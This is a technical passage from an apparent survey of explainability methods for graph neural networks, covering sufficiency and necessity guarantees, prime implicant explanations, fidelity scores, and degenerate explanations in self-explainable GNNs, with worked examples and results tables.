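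Verifying changes to edges is difficult too. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, note that the problem is NP-complete and that existing verifiers can handle only very small GNNs, such as those with three layers. Their tool, RobLight, starts with a fast check that may be inconclusive. If it is, RobLight picks an edge whose presence is uncertain and repeats the check on the graph with and without that edge. This is faster than earlier tools in practice, but in the worst case the number of checks doubles with each additional uncertain edge. RobLight also doesn't handle changes to features.

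Limiting the number of changes makes a guarantee easier to obtain. In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for a subgraph that preserves the predicted label by itself and whose removal changes that label. Both conditions must still hold after any addition or deletion of up to $k$ edges elsewhere in the graph. An explanation for one molecule could then also hold for molecules that differ from it by a few bonds. Even with this limit, checking whether a given subgraph meets these conditions is co-NP-hard in general, though some cases are tractable.

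*Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool whose verification step runs the model on the explanation subgraph alone. This is an ordinary sufficiency test with one altered input, so "verification" here doesn't mean a proof over many inputs.

### Guarantees with a stated probability

A guarantee with no exceptions can require a very large subset, so some researchers allow a small chance of failure. In the definition that Bassan and colleagues use, a subset $S$ is $\delta$-sufficient if

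$$P\big(\Phi(X') = \Phi(X) \mid X'_S = X_S\big) \geq \delta$$

where the altered inputs $X'$ come from a chosen distribution. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives the strict guarantee, at least when every allowed input has some chance of occurring. If the features are independent, this probability is the same as RDT-fidelity, and Zorro's targets of 0.85 and 0.98 are values of $\delta$. Zorro only estimates the probability from samples, though, while a formal method has to calculate it.

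This relaxation makes explanations smaller but can make them harder to find, because keeping more features no longer always helps. Suppose all three papers in the example contain "neural", "network" and "gene", so the score is −0.5 and the label is "other". With equal odds and one draw per word, the label stays "other" with the following probabilities.

| Words kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.625 |
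| neural | 0.5 |
| neural, network | 0.5 |
| gene | 1 |
| network, gene | 1 |

Keeping "neural" lowers the probability because the word counts against the label. As a result, the deletion algorithm can return a larger subset than necessary. With $\delta = 0.6$, suppose it tries to drop "gene" first. It has to keep the word, because "neural" and "network" alone reach only 0.5. It then drops the other two words and returns "gene", although it could now drop that word too, since the empty subset reaches 0.625.

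Bassan and colleagues report that, because of this problem, finding a subset-minimal explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the strict version takes polynomial time. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead compute subsets from which no single feature can be dropped, although dropping several at once might still leave a sufficient subset. For decision trees this takes polynomial time, and in their experiments the results were usually subset-minimal. Their methods also cover naive Bayes classifiers and several kinds of logical classifier, but not GNNs.

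This problem does not arise when one list of features is chosen for a whole dataset. Bassan and colleagues average the probability over all inputs and prove that keeping another feature can never lower this average. In the example, keeping "neural" lowers the probability for some inputs but raises the average over all eight combinations of words from 0.53 to 0.56. The deletion algorithm therefore works again. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the algorithm takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network.

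In a fixed dataset, however, an input may be the only one with its retained values. Its probability is then 1 whatever the model does, so a list long enough to tell all the inputs apart would pass without revealing anything about the model.

### When only the whole neighbourhood is sufficient

All the guarantees so far ensure only that the predicted label stays the same. A stricter guarantee would keep the model's exact probabilities the same, but Azzolin and colleagues prove that this requirement makes explanations useless for some GNNs. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does.

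The theorem applies to injective GNNs, which give different outputs for any two different inputs that lie entirely within their receptive field. It assumes two classes and changes that only delete elements. The argument is short for a GNN with $L$ layers that labels a node.

1. Changes more than $L$ links away are outside the computation graph, so they never affect the output.
2. Within $L$ links, any deletion gives the model a different input, and an injective model responds with different probabilities.
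3. An explanation that leaves out part of this neighbourhood is therefore not strictly sufficient, because deleting that part changes the output.
4. An explanation that extends beyond the neighbourhood is not strictly necessary, because it contains elements that make no difference.

The only strictly faithful explanation is thus the whole $L$-hop neighbourhood, or the whole graph if the GNN labels whole graphs. This explanation is the same whatever the model has learned, so it gives no information about how this particular model works.

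Sufficiency is harder to guarantee when additions to the graph are allowed. Adding a pattern typical of the other class might change the prediction, however much of the original graph the explanation contains. Azzolin and colleagues note that there may then be no strictly faithful explanation.

A GNN needs injectivity to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. But injectivity is a strong assumption, because many GNNs average over neighbours, and an average can stay the same when the graph changes. In the three-node example, deleting two of the three identical papers leaves every average and the score of 1.5 unchanged. One paper with all its features is therefore strictly sufficient for its own label, even though its neighbourhood contains all three papers.

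The theorem also counts any change in the probabilities, however small. Azzolin and colleagues accept that explanations can be smaller and more informative if they only have to be faithful enough, and that a change in confidence often doesn't change the label. In the three-node example, if the only allowed change is deleting words, keeping the exact probability requires all six "neural" and "network" entries, while keeping the label requires two.

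The size of the smallest subset that guarantees a label depends on what the model computes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies prime implicant explanations where the graph can be changed only by deleting elements. If a model checks whether a graph contains at least one edge, any single edge guarantees a positive label, even in a graph with millions of edges. Similarly, if a model detects a pattern such as a nitro group in a molecule, one copy of the pattern is enough, as long as nothing else in the graph can cancel its effect.

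Other models have no short explanations. Suppose a model classifies graphs by whether they contain an isolated node, and the input graph contains none. If an explanation includes no edge at some node, deleting that node's edges isolates it and changes the label. The explanation must therefore include an edge at every node. Each edge touches only two nodes, so an explanation for a graph with 1,000 nodes needs at least 500 edges.

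## What a sufficient subset leaves out

A subset that provably guarantees the label may still omit features that affect the model's score. In the three-node example, where the model computes neural + network − 2 × gene − 0.5, keeping "neural" and "gene" guarantees the label. A user who sees only those two words would not learn that "network" also raises the score.

Researchers call an explanation "complete" in two different senses. It can mean that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output, or that the explanation lists every sufficient reason. Users may expect a complete explanation to cover everything the model uses, which is much more than either.

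### Attributions that add up

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients is complete in this sense. With an all-zero baseline, as in the APEX example, it assigns 1 each to "neural" and "network" and 0 to "gene". But every subset that guarantees the label includes "gene", and a user who kept only the words with positive scores would drop it.

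The total also doesn't determine how the method divides it among the words. A paper that contains all three words has the same score as the all-zero input, −0.5, so using that paper as the baseline also gives attributions that must add up to 2. But "neural" and "network" now have the same values in the baseline as in the input, so the method assigns the full 2 to "gene".

| Baseline | neural | network | gene | Sum |
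|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three words | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Shapley values also add up, but *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that they can give credit to a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. One of the paper's classifiers has three binary features. It outputs the second feature if the first is 1, and the third if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0, and the first two features are enough to guarantee this, but the third still gets a nonzero Shapley value.

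If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values for this prediction are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. They add up to −0.5, which is the output (0) minus the average output (0.5). The third feature gets a nonzero score although it can't affect the output while the first feature is 1. Huang and Marques-Silva also found the opposite error, in which a feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient subset gets a score of zero.

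They conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions, but whether they are depends on what the user wants to know. The third feature affects the average output when the first is unknown, and Shapley values reflect such cases. But a user who takes a nonzero score to mean that the feature helped determine this particular prediction will sometimes be wrong.

### The complete reason

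In formal explainability, the complete reason for a prediction combines all of its prime implicant explanations. The three-node example has two of them, "neural" with no "gene" and "network" with no "gene", so the complete reason is

(neural or network) and not gene.

This shows how the words relate, which neither explanation does alone. "Gene" must be absent, while either "neural" or "network" can replace the other. Removing only "neural" therefore doesn't change any label, even though it belongs to a minimal sufficient subset.

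Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it belongs to every prime implicant explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. "Gene" is necessary, while "neural" and "network" are only relevant. In another of their examples, a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of its first three features are 1, and ignores the fourth. If all four features are 1, any two of the first three form an explanation, so no feature is necessary and any one explanation leaves out a relevant feature.

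Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be much harder than deciding whether it is necessary. Necessity takes only the single check described earlier, in which just that feature varies. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, although checking one subset for sufficiency is fast for these classifiers. An auditor who wants to show that a sensitive attribute plays no part in any explanation has to decide whether it is relevant.

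The complete reason for one prediction can also omit part of the model's rule. For a paper that contains "neural" but not "network" or "gene", the complete reason is "neural and not gene", which leaves out that "network" could have replaced "neural" without changing the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues note in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that the full set of prime implicants of a logical formula is enough to reconstruct it. For a classifier, that means collecting the prime implicants over all inputs, not just the one the user asked about.

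Even the reconstructed rule leaves out some of what the model uses, because it covers only labels. If the weight of "gene" were −3 instead of −2, every combination of the three words would keep its label and its complete reason. But for a paper with all three words, the probability of "machine learning" would fall from 0.38 to 0.18. The rule also doesn't show how the model arrives at the label. A table listing the label for each of the eight combinations would have the same complete reasons as the weighted sum, so no list of input features could show which of the two the model uses.

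### Sufficient subsets and label-changing sets

A set of features is label-changing if altering only those features, while the others keep their true values, can change the label. A set is therefore enough to keep the label exactly when the remaining features are not label-changing. In the three-node example, the minimal label-changing sets are {gene} and {neural, network}, because the label can be changed by adding "gene" or by removing both "neural" and "network".

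The link to sufficient subsets follows in two steps, where "sufficient" means that the subset guarantees the label.

1. Every sufficient subset shares at least one feature with every label-changing set. If it shared none with one of them, altering that set would change the label while the whole subset kept its true values, so the subset would not be sufficient.
2. Every subset that shares a feature with all the label-changing sets is sufficient. If it were not, altering features outside it could change the label. Those outside features would then be a label-changing set that shares nothing with the subset.

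A minimal sufficient subset is therefore a minimal selection that includes at least one feature from each label-changing set. The only such selections from {gene} and {neural, network} are "gene" with "neural" and "gene" with "network". The same argument works in reverse. The minimal selections that include at least one feature from each of these two explanations are "gene" alone and "neural" with "network", which are the label-changing sets again. Huang and Marques-Silva call this minimal hitting set duality and use it to point out that the same features are relevant in both kinds of explanation.

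A prediction can have far more minimal sufficient subsets than minimal label-changing sets. Suppose a model gives a paper a certain label exactly when the paper contains at least one word from each of ten pairs, and this paper contains all 20 words. Removing both words in any pair changes the label, so there are ten minimal label-changing sets. A minimal sufficient subset contains one word from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. A user who sees one of these subsets sees only ten of the 20 words and doesn't learn that each has a substitute.

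The two lists also have different practical uses. Someone whose loan application a model has rejected needs to know what to change, and a sufficient subset doesn't provide that information. In the three-node example, a user who knows only the explanation "neural" with no "gene" might delete "neural" and find that the label stays the same.

### Several disjoint explanations for one prediction

Funke and colleagues used a variant of Zorro to test whether real predictions have several separate explanations. Each time the variant finds an explanation, it starts two new searches, one without the features already used and one without the nodes already used. It stops when the remaining input as a whole can't reach the target RDT-fidelity.

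With a target of 0.85, about half of the 300 nodes in the study had between 2 and 10 disjoint explanations. Multiple explanations occurred with all the GNNs tested. Funke and colleagues expect many more if explanations could overlap. The search is also greedy, so one explanation may include unnecessary elements that could have been part of another.

Two explanations are "disjoint" here if they share no entry of the feature table, but they can still share words. If "neural" in one paper is enough to preserve the label, and so is "neural" in a neighbouring paper, the two entries count as disjoint explanations. The reported counts therefore combine redundancy between different words with redundancy between papers that contain the same word. Funke and colleagues describe the result as duplicated information flow, which fits both kinds.

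If these subsets guaranteed the label, the number of disjoint ones would indicate how robust the prediction is. Any set of features that changes the label has to include a feature from each sufficient subset, so changing a prediction with ten disjoint subsets would take changes to at least ten features. By the same reasoning, the three-node example can't have two disjoint subsets that guarantee the label, because changing "gene" alone can change the label.

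Zorro's subsets don't have that guarantee. If "gene" is drawn at the 1% rate used earlier, "neural" and "network" each preserve the label 99% of the time. Zorro could return them as two disjoint explanations, and neither would include the one word that can overturn the prediction. Several disjoint explanations are good evidence that the model has redundant information, but not that the prediction holds under every small change.

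### Trivial explanations

Common sufficiency tests are weaker still, because they check only whether the model gives the same label when it receives the subset alone. Azzolin and colleagues call a subgraph $R$ of a graph $G$ a trivial explanation for a model $g$ if it passes this test, so that $g(R) = g(G)$, and no smaller subgraph of $G$ does. They introduced the term because the training losses of several self-explainable GNNs favour such subgraphs. A prime implicant explanation must also keep the label whichever of the deleted parts are restored.

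Two different classifiers can provably have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. For graphs with at least one node, one classifier gives a positive label if the graph contains at least one edge, and the other does so if no node is isolated.

1. Suppose both labels are positive. The graph then has an edge. Any single edge with its two endpoints is a graph that contains an edge and has no isolated node, so it gets a positive label from both classifiers. A single node gets a negative label from both. The trivial explanations are therefore the individual edges, whichever classifier made the prediction.
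2. Suppose both labels are negative. The graph then has no edges, and any single node gets a negative label from both classifiers. The trivial explanations are the individual nodes.

The two classifiers differ on a graph with three nodes and one edge, which the first labels positive and the second labels negative. Any one of the three nodes is an equally valid trivial explanation of the negative label, because each is isolated when the model receives it alone. A user would expect the explanation to be the node that is isolated in the full graph.

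Azzolin and colleagues point out that if the classifiers agree on many graphs, the explanations collected from those graphs are also the same for each classifier. A summary of the whole model built from these explanations therefore could not show how the classifiers differ.

Prime implicant explanations can distinguish the two classifiers. In a triangle, one edge is enough to guarantee the first classifier's label, but the second classifier needs two because every node must keep a link. In general, prime implicants are at least as informative as trivial explanations. Every trivial explanation is a prime implicant explanation of itself, since nothing smaller inside it gets the same label. Two classifiers with the same prime implicants over all graphs must therefore have the same trivial explanations.

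The same problem affects word features. A model that ignores "gene" and computes neural + network − 0.5 gives a different label from the three-node model for three of the eight combinations of words. Yet for both models, with zero filling, the smallest subset that preserves "machine learning" is always a single word, "neural" or "network", and the smallest one that preserves "other" is always empty, so no trivial explanation includes "gene". If a paper contains all three words, the three-node model predicts "other" because of "gene". The prime implicant explanation is "gene", while the trivial explanation is the empty subset.

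### Where trivial explanations are enough

Azzolin and colleagues also prove a result in favour of trivial explanations. If a classifier detects a pattern that is present in the graph, every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant explanation. For a model that detects nitro groups, for example, both kinds of explanation consist of a single nitro group, which stays in the molecule whichever other atoms are added back.

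This covers a good deal of practical work, since research on explaining GNNs often assumes that the task is to find a pattern, or motif. For these tasks, the test that needs little compute finds a subset that also comes with a guarantee, at least against deletions.

However, the result applies only to positive labels. Deleting atoms can't create a nitro group, so for a molecule without one, any single atom is a sufficient but uninformative explanation of the negative label.

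The proof also assumes that an explanation keeps all the links between its nodes. Suppose a classifier labels a graph positive if it contains two nodes with no link between them. The chain a–b–c is positive because a and c are not linked. If explanations can drop links, then a and b without their link also get a positive label on their own, but restoring the link makes the label negative. This pair is a trivial explanation but not a prime implicant. Many methods select individual edges, so the exception matters whenever a model depends on something being absent.

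It is also unclear whether a trained GNN has learned to detect only the pattern. The theorem's condition concerns what the model computes, so it isn't enough for the dataset's labels to depend on a motif.

### Requiring necessity too

One remedy is to look for a subset that is necessary as well as sufficient. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, do this with a method called CF², short for counterfactual and factual reasoning. It learns a mask $M$ over the edges and a mask $F$ over the features by minimising

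$$\|M\|_1 + \|F\|_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)L_c\big)$$

The first two terms add up the mask weights, so they penalise size. The other two are

$$L_f = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + p_r^{\text{keep}} - p_c^{\text{keep}}\big)$$

$$L_c = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + p_c^{\text{drop}} - p_r^{\text{drop}}\big)$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the original label and $p_r$ that of the most likely other label. "Keep" means the model receives only the explanation, and "drop" means it receives everything else. $L_f$ is zero when $p_c$ exceeds $p_r$ by at least $\gamma$ with the explanation alone, and $L_c$ is zero when $p_r$ exceeds $p_c$ by at least $\gamma$ without the explanation. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.6, which puts slightly more weight on sufficiency. After training, they keep the elements with a mask value above 0.5.

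In the three-node example with zero filling, keeping only "neural" gives $L_f$ = 0.26 and $L_c$ = 0.74, since "network" preserves the label when "neural" is missing. Keeping both words lowers these losses to 0 and 0.26. The weighted loss falls from 0.45 to 0.10, which easily outweighs the penalty for a second word at any value of $\lambda$ in the paper (20 to 1,000). The necessity term thus recovers the missing substitute. But CF² would still leave out "gene", because zeroing a word that is already absent changes neither loss.

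Tan and colleagues measured how often the explanation alone preserved the label (sufficiency) and how often removing it changed the label (necessity). The table shows these percentages for a subset of the Mutagenicity molecules with a known explanation, and for word features on CiteSeer. CF-GNNExplainer searches only for necessary subsets.

| Method | Molecules: sufficiency | Molecules: necessity | CiteSeer words: sufficiency | CiteSeer words: necessity |
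|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 97.4 | 71.8 | 99.5 | 71.6 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.5 | 96.3 | 92.5 | 72.1 |
| CF² | 100.0 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 74.6 |

On the molecules, a search for necessity alone finds subsets that almost never preserve the label by themselves, because breaking a few bonds of the relevant group can change the prediction even when those bonds alone can't produce it. CF² does well on both necessity and sufficiency, with about 15 edges per explanation.

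The advantage is much smaller for word features. Tan and colleagues report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two measures, of 83.6 for CF² and 72.8 for GNNExplainer. But the harmonic mean of GNNExplainer's two scores, 99.5 and 71.6, is 83.3, so either the 72.8 or one of those two scores is a misprint. If the two scores are right, the methods are practically tied. Even with CF², removing the roughly 63 selected features left the label unchanged for a quarter of the papers, so the remaining features were often sufficient too.

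### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object that the balance in CF² depends on a weight that someone has to choose. They propose to maximise a single quantity from the theory of causation, the probability that the label stays the same with the explanation and changes without it:

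$$PNS(S) = P\big(\text{label stays with } S \text{ and changes without } S\big)$$

This depends on how often both things are true of the same case, which the separate probabilities don't determine. If the label stays with $S$ in 90% of cases and changes without it in 80%, both could be true in anything from 70% to 80% of cases. Cai and colleagues therefore maximise the lowest possible value:

$$PNS(S) \geq \max\big\{0,\; P(\text{stays with } S) + P(\text{changes without } S) - 1\big\}$$

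The bound is exact if no case fails both conditions. A case fails both when the label changes if only $S$ is kept but stays the same if $S$ is removed.

Their method, NSEG, uses the model's class probabilities in this formula. If removing the explanation is the only alternative, the bound for "neural" in the three-node example is 0.62 + 0.38 − 1 = 0, and for "neural" and "network" together it is 0.82 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.44. NSEG actually averages over many random alternatives to the explanation, while CF² considers only one.

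The objectives are more similar than the criticism implies. With two classes, equal weights and neither loss at zero, the weighted loss of CF² equals $\gamma$ minus this simple version of the bound, so minimising one maximises the other. NSEG also has its own weights, for mask size and for how close the mask values are to 0 or 1, which Cai and colleagues set separately for each dataset.

The comparison uses the harmonic mean of each method's necessity and sufficiency, calculated after converting the edge masks to hard masks. The last column shows results for a version of NSEG that optimises only necessity.

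| Dataset | CF² | NSEG | NSEG, necessity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 43.7 | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 43.0 | 39.3 | 64.8 |
| Tree-Grid | 48.8 | 99.6 | 62.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 97.9 | 98.6 | 32.6 |
| MSRC_21 | 64.2 | 78.8 | 64.4 |

NSEG beats CF² on four of the five datasets, though only narrowly on Mutagenicity. On Tree-Cycles, the version of NSEG that ignores sufficiency gets a higher combined score than the full method. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the conversion to hard masks, which reduced necessity to 25%. Optimising a soft mask for both sufficiency and necessity therefore doesn't ensure that the final subset has them. On MSRC_21, a set of graphs made from images, GNNExplainer scored 92.6 although it optimises only for sufficiency.

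Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On BA-Shapes, CF² scored 72.1 in the paper by Tan and colleagues and 43.7 here, with the same formula but separately trained models.

NSEG also doesn't select words. Its feature mask has one value per node, so it keeps or removes all of a node's features together.

### When necessity is the wrong demand

Requiring necessity can rule out correct explanations when a model has redundant evidence. If a model checks whether a graph contains an edge, any one edge is a sufficient explanation. But removing that edge doesn't change the prediction as long as another remains, so its necessity is zero. Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so the explanation's faithfulness is also zero.

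An explanation has perfect sufficiency only if it contains a prime implicant explanation, which is a minimal part of the graph that guarantees the prediction. It has some necessity only if it shares an element with every prime implicant explanation. Suppose a model predicts one class if a graph has any edges and another if it has none. Each edge is then a prime implicant explanation, so an explanation has some necessity only if it includes all the edges. In a graph with a million edges, a single edge is perfectly sufficient, but an explanation with any necessity must list all million.

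Funke and colleagues similarly object that common fidelity scores rely on the assumption that nothing outside the explanation could also preserve the prediction. Their disjoint explanations show that this is often false. A low necessity score may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the model can predict the same label from other evidence.

### Necessity scores that ignore padding

Common necessity scores also fail to penalise explanations for including irrelevant parts of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* with a chain of nodes and a one-layer GNN. The prediction for the first node depends only on that node and its neighbour. One explanation contains only the edge between them, and another contains the whole chain. Fidelity-plus deletes the entire explanation, which cuts the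 first node off from its neighbour in both cases, so both explanations get the same score.

Robust fidelity-plus, which deletes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability, has the same flaw. If that probability is 0.3, the one relevant edge is deleted 30% of the time, however many irrelevant edges the explanation also contains.

Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. If only one edge is relevant and the tester deletes one at random, the chance of removing the relevant edge falls as the explanation grows.

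| Edges in the explanation | Each edge deleted with probability 0.3 | Exactly one edge deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The number of deletions can't be proportional to the explanation's size, because the chance of deleting the relevant edge would again stay constant. It can't be proportional to the input graph's size either, because the same explanation would then get different results in different graphs. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the number of edges deleted from it is 10% of the number in the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, the relevant edge is deleted half the time, and in a graph with 20 edges it always is. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base the number on the average size of the graphs in the dataset.

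They tested both scores on GSAT's explanations for the Motif2 dataset. Higher scores mean more necessity.

| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fidelity-plus | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Fixed number of deletions | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Robust fidelity-plus slightly favours the explanation that is three times as large, while the corrected score clearly favours the smaller one. The corrected test deletes about 30% of an average graph's edges in both cases. This removes nearly all of the top-ranked edges when the explanation is small, but only a random third of the explanation when it is large, including many low-ranked edges whose removal has less effect.

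The correction still depends on the number of deletions. In the three-node example, deleting either "neural" or "network" alone doesn't change the label, so with one deletion the pair would get a label-based necessity of zero. Deleting both changes the label, so with two deletions the necessity would be 1. If the explanation also includes "gene", only one of the three possible pairs of deletions changes the label, and the two-deletion necessity falls to 1/3.

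So the corrected score treats "gene" as unnecessary, although no subset can guarantee the label without it. Like sufficiency scores that only remove input, it can't detect the role of an absent word.

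## Models that select their own sufficient subset

A self-explainable GNN has a feature-reduction step built into it. A selector scores the nodes or edges of the input and passes on part of it, and a classifier predicts the label from that part. If $e$ is the selector and $g$ the classifier, the model's output for a graph $G$ is

$$\Phi(G) = g(e(G))$$

Developers train the selector $e$ and the classifier together and present the selected part, $R = e(G)$, as the explanation. The prediction already comes from this subset, so nobody has to search for a sufficient one afterwards, but the explanation may still be unfaithful. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations in several of these models and in the scores used to judge them. Azzolin and colleagues report that the same study found that the classifiers of popular models seem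 to be more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

### What the training losses reward

The losses of these models add a penalty to the ordinary prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$, since a selector without one could simply pass on the whole graph. SMGNN penalises size. If $p_{uv}$ is the selector's score for the edge between $u$ and $v$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v) \in E} \big[\lambda_1\, p_{uv} + \lambda_2\, H(p_{uv})\big]$$

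where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a score. The entropy term pushes scores towards 0 or 1, as in GNNExplainer. (The published formula lacks the minus signs and would reward scores near 0.5, but the accompanying text describes the opposite effect.)

GSAT uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much the selection can reveal about the input. Its loss is

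$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_1 \sum_{(u,v) \in E} \left[ p_{uv} \ln\frac{p_{uv}}{r} + (1-p_{uv}) \ln\frac{1-p_{uv}}{1-r} \right]$$

GSAT treats a score as the probability of keeping an edge, and $r$ is the default probability. With $r = 0.7$, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_1$ is 0 for a score of 0.7, 0.36 for a score of 1 and 1.20 for a score of 0. The score of an "unimportant" edge therefore ends up near 0.7, and the classifier still receives that edge most of the time.

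In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both losses are lowest exactly when every explanation is trivial, meaning a smallest part of the input that gets the same label by itself. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The classifier would give the true label to any graph, including a fragment.
- The selector's scores are all 0 or 1 (or, for GSAT, $r$ or 1).
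- The whole model has perfect accuracy.

Perfect accuracy minimizes the prediction loss, leaving only the penalty, which is $\lambda_1|R|/|E|$ for SMGNN and $\lambda_1|R|\ln(1/r)$ for GSAT. Both penalties grow with the size of $R$, so the best selection is the smallest one that the classifier still labels correctly.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. In a graph with 40 blue and 30 red nodes, a single blue node is a trivial explanation because it also has "more blue than red", but nobody could tell from it which colour was in the majority in the full graph. A GSAT model in a later experiment behaved much like this, classifying the graphs perfectly while usually highlighting one blue node or one red node. Either its selector counted the nodes, or its classifier did, using nodes outside the explanation that still reached it at reduced strength.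 In both cases, the counting is not visible in the explanation.

### Selections that encode the answer

The assumption about fragments is the least realistic of the three. The classifier trains only on what the selector sends it, so it can learn to treat fragments as a code for the label instead of labeling them by the rules of the task.

In the three-node example, the score is neural + network − 2 × gene − 0.5. If every paper also contains the words "the" and "of", a selector that sees the full input can compute the score and keep only "the" when it is above 0 and only "of" otherwise. The classifier then only needs to learn one response to each word.

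| Topic words in the papers | Score | Selected word | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural, network | 1.5 | the | machine learning |
| neural | 0.5 | the | machine learning |
| neural, network, gene | −0.5 | of | other |
| none | −0.5 | of | other |

The model never makes a mistake under this rule, and its classifier predicts from one word. But that word appears in every paper, so it can't explain why the labels differ. They differ because the model selects either "the" or "of" based on words that the user doesn't see.

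This is another case of label leakage. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) also defines feature leakage, in which a selection reveals the values of unselected features. The example has feature leakage too, because selecting "the" reveals that "gene" is absent.

Researchers found this problem in other kinds of data before they studied it in GNNs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* applied the instance-wise selection method of Chen and colleagues to images of handwritten digits, with a limit of one pixel per image, and the classifier reached 96.0% accuracy. The selector can encode its own prediction in the position of the pixel it selects, so the classifier can identify the digit even though one pixel can't show which digit it belongs to.

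The paper proves that the training objective itself favors this behavior. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a size penalty selects at most one feature per input. Noisy labels don't prevent this behavior, because different combinations of selected features can also represent different degrees of certainty.

A related proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. In the paper's medical example, cardiac imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk when the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray is more useful when the level is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant scan and pass only that scan to the classifier. The classifier uses the type of scan to determine which rule to apply, so the explanation omits troponin even though it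 matters for every patient.

Retraining a model on the selected features doesn't reveal the code, because the new model can learn it too. The paper's remedy, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on random subsets in which each feature has an even chance of being kept, whatever the input. Whether "the" or "of" is kept in these subsets doesn't depend on the label, so the evaluator can't learn to use them as a code.

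This remedy is not easy to apply to graphs. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, point out that deleting random nodes can change the correct answer. For example, a graph labeled as having more blue nodes than red may have fewer blue than red after deletion, and the evaluator would then train on a wrong label. They also cite later work in which EVAL-X failed to detect degenerate selections.

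### Degenerate explanations in GNNs

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues call an explanation degenerate if it encodes the label but is unrelated to how the model infers it. Their main example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the label says whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes have no links and appear in every graph, so their presence gives no information about the label. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then output the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise.

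Accuracy stays perfect, and the penalties don't discourage the code. Its explanation contains only one node, the minimum allowed. With node scores in place of edge scores, the penalty is $\lambda_1/|V|$ for SMGNN, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, and $\lambda_1\ln(1/r)$ for GSAT. No other explanation can have a lower loss. Azzolin and colleagues prove the same for three other models, provided that the input determines the label, the scores are hard, and every graph contains one such uninformative node for each class.

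For SMGNN and GSAT, the penalty can even favour the code over a better explanation. A nitro group has three atoms, so selecting it incurs a larger penalty than selecting one carbon or hydrogen atom that stands for the label. The code's meaning is also arbitrary. Swapping green and violet in both the selector and the classifier gives a model with identical predictions and the opposite explanations.

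These proofs show that such a model can be optimal, but they don't show that training will produce one. Someone who controls the training can plant degenerate explanations deliberately, but they also arise in ordinary training.

### Why common scores miss them

In the word example, keeping only "of" and setting everything else to zero gives a score of −0.5. The selector picks "of" again and the label stays the same, so the explanation passes as sufficient. If the tester removes "of" instead, the selector still selects its position, which is now empty, and the classifier receives a blank input, so the explanation also passes as necessary. Necessity scores can't reveal this problem because the classifier does depend on the code word.

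The test works only if the tester reruns the whole model. The classifier already made its prediction from the selected part, so giving it that part again would test nothing.

Filling in the rest at random is more revealing. If the tester keeps "of" and gives each topic word an even chance of appearing, the label stays "other" in 5 of the 8 combinations. An empty explanation does equally well if the filling always includes "the" and "of", as the real papers in this example do.

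Scores that delete only edges fail on RBGV because the label depends on the number of nodes of each colour. The model can ignore the edges, so deleting them doesn't change its prediction.

### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues propose a score, the extension sufficiency test (EST), that covers everything between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(\Phi(G), \Phi(G')\big)$$

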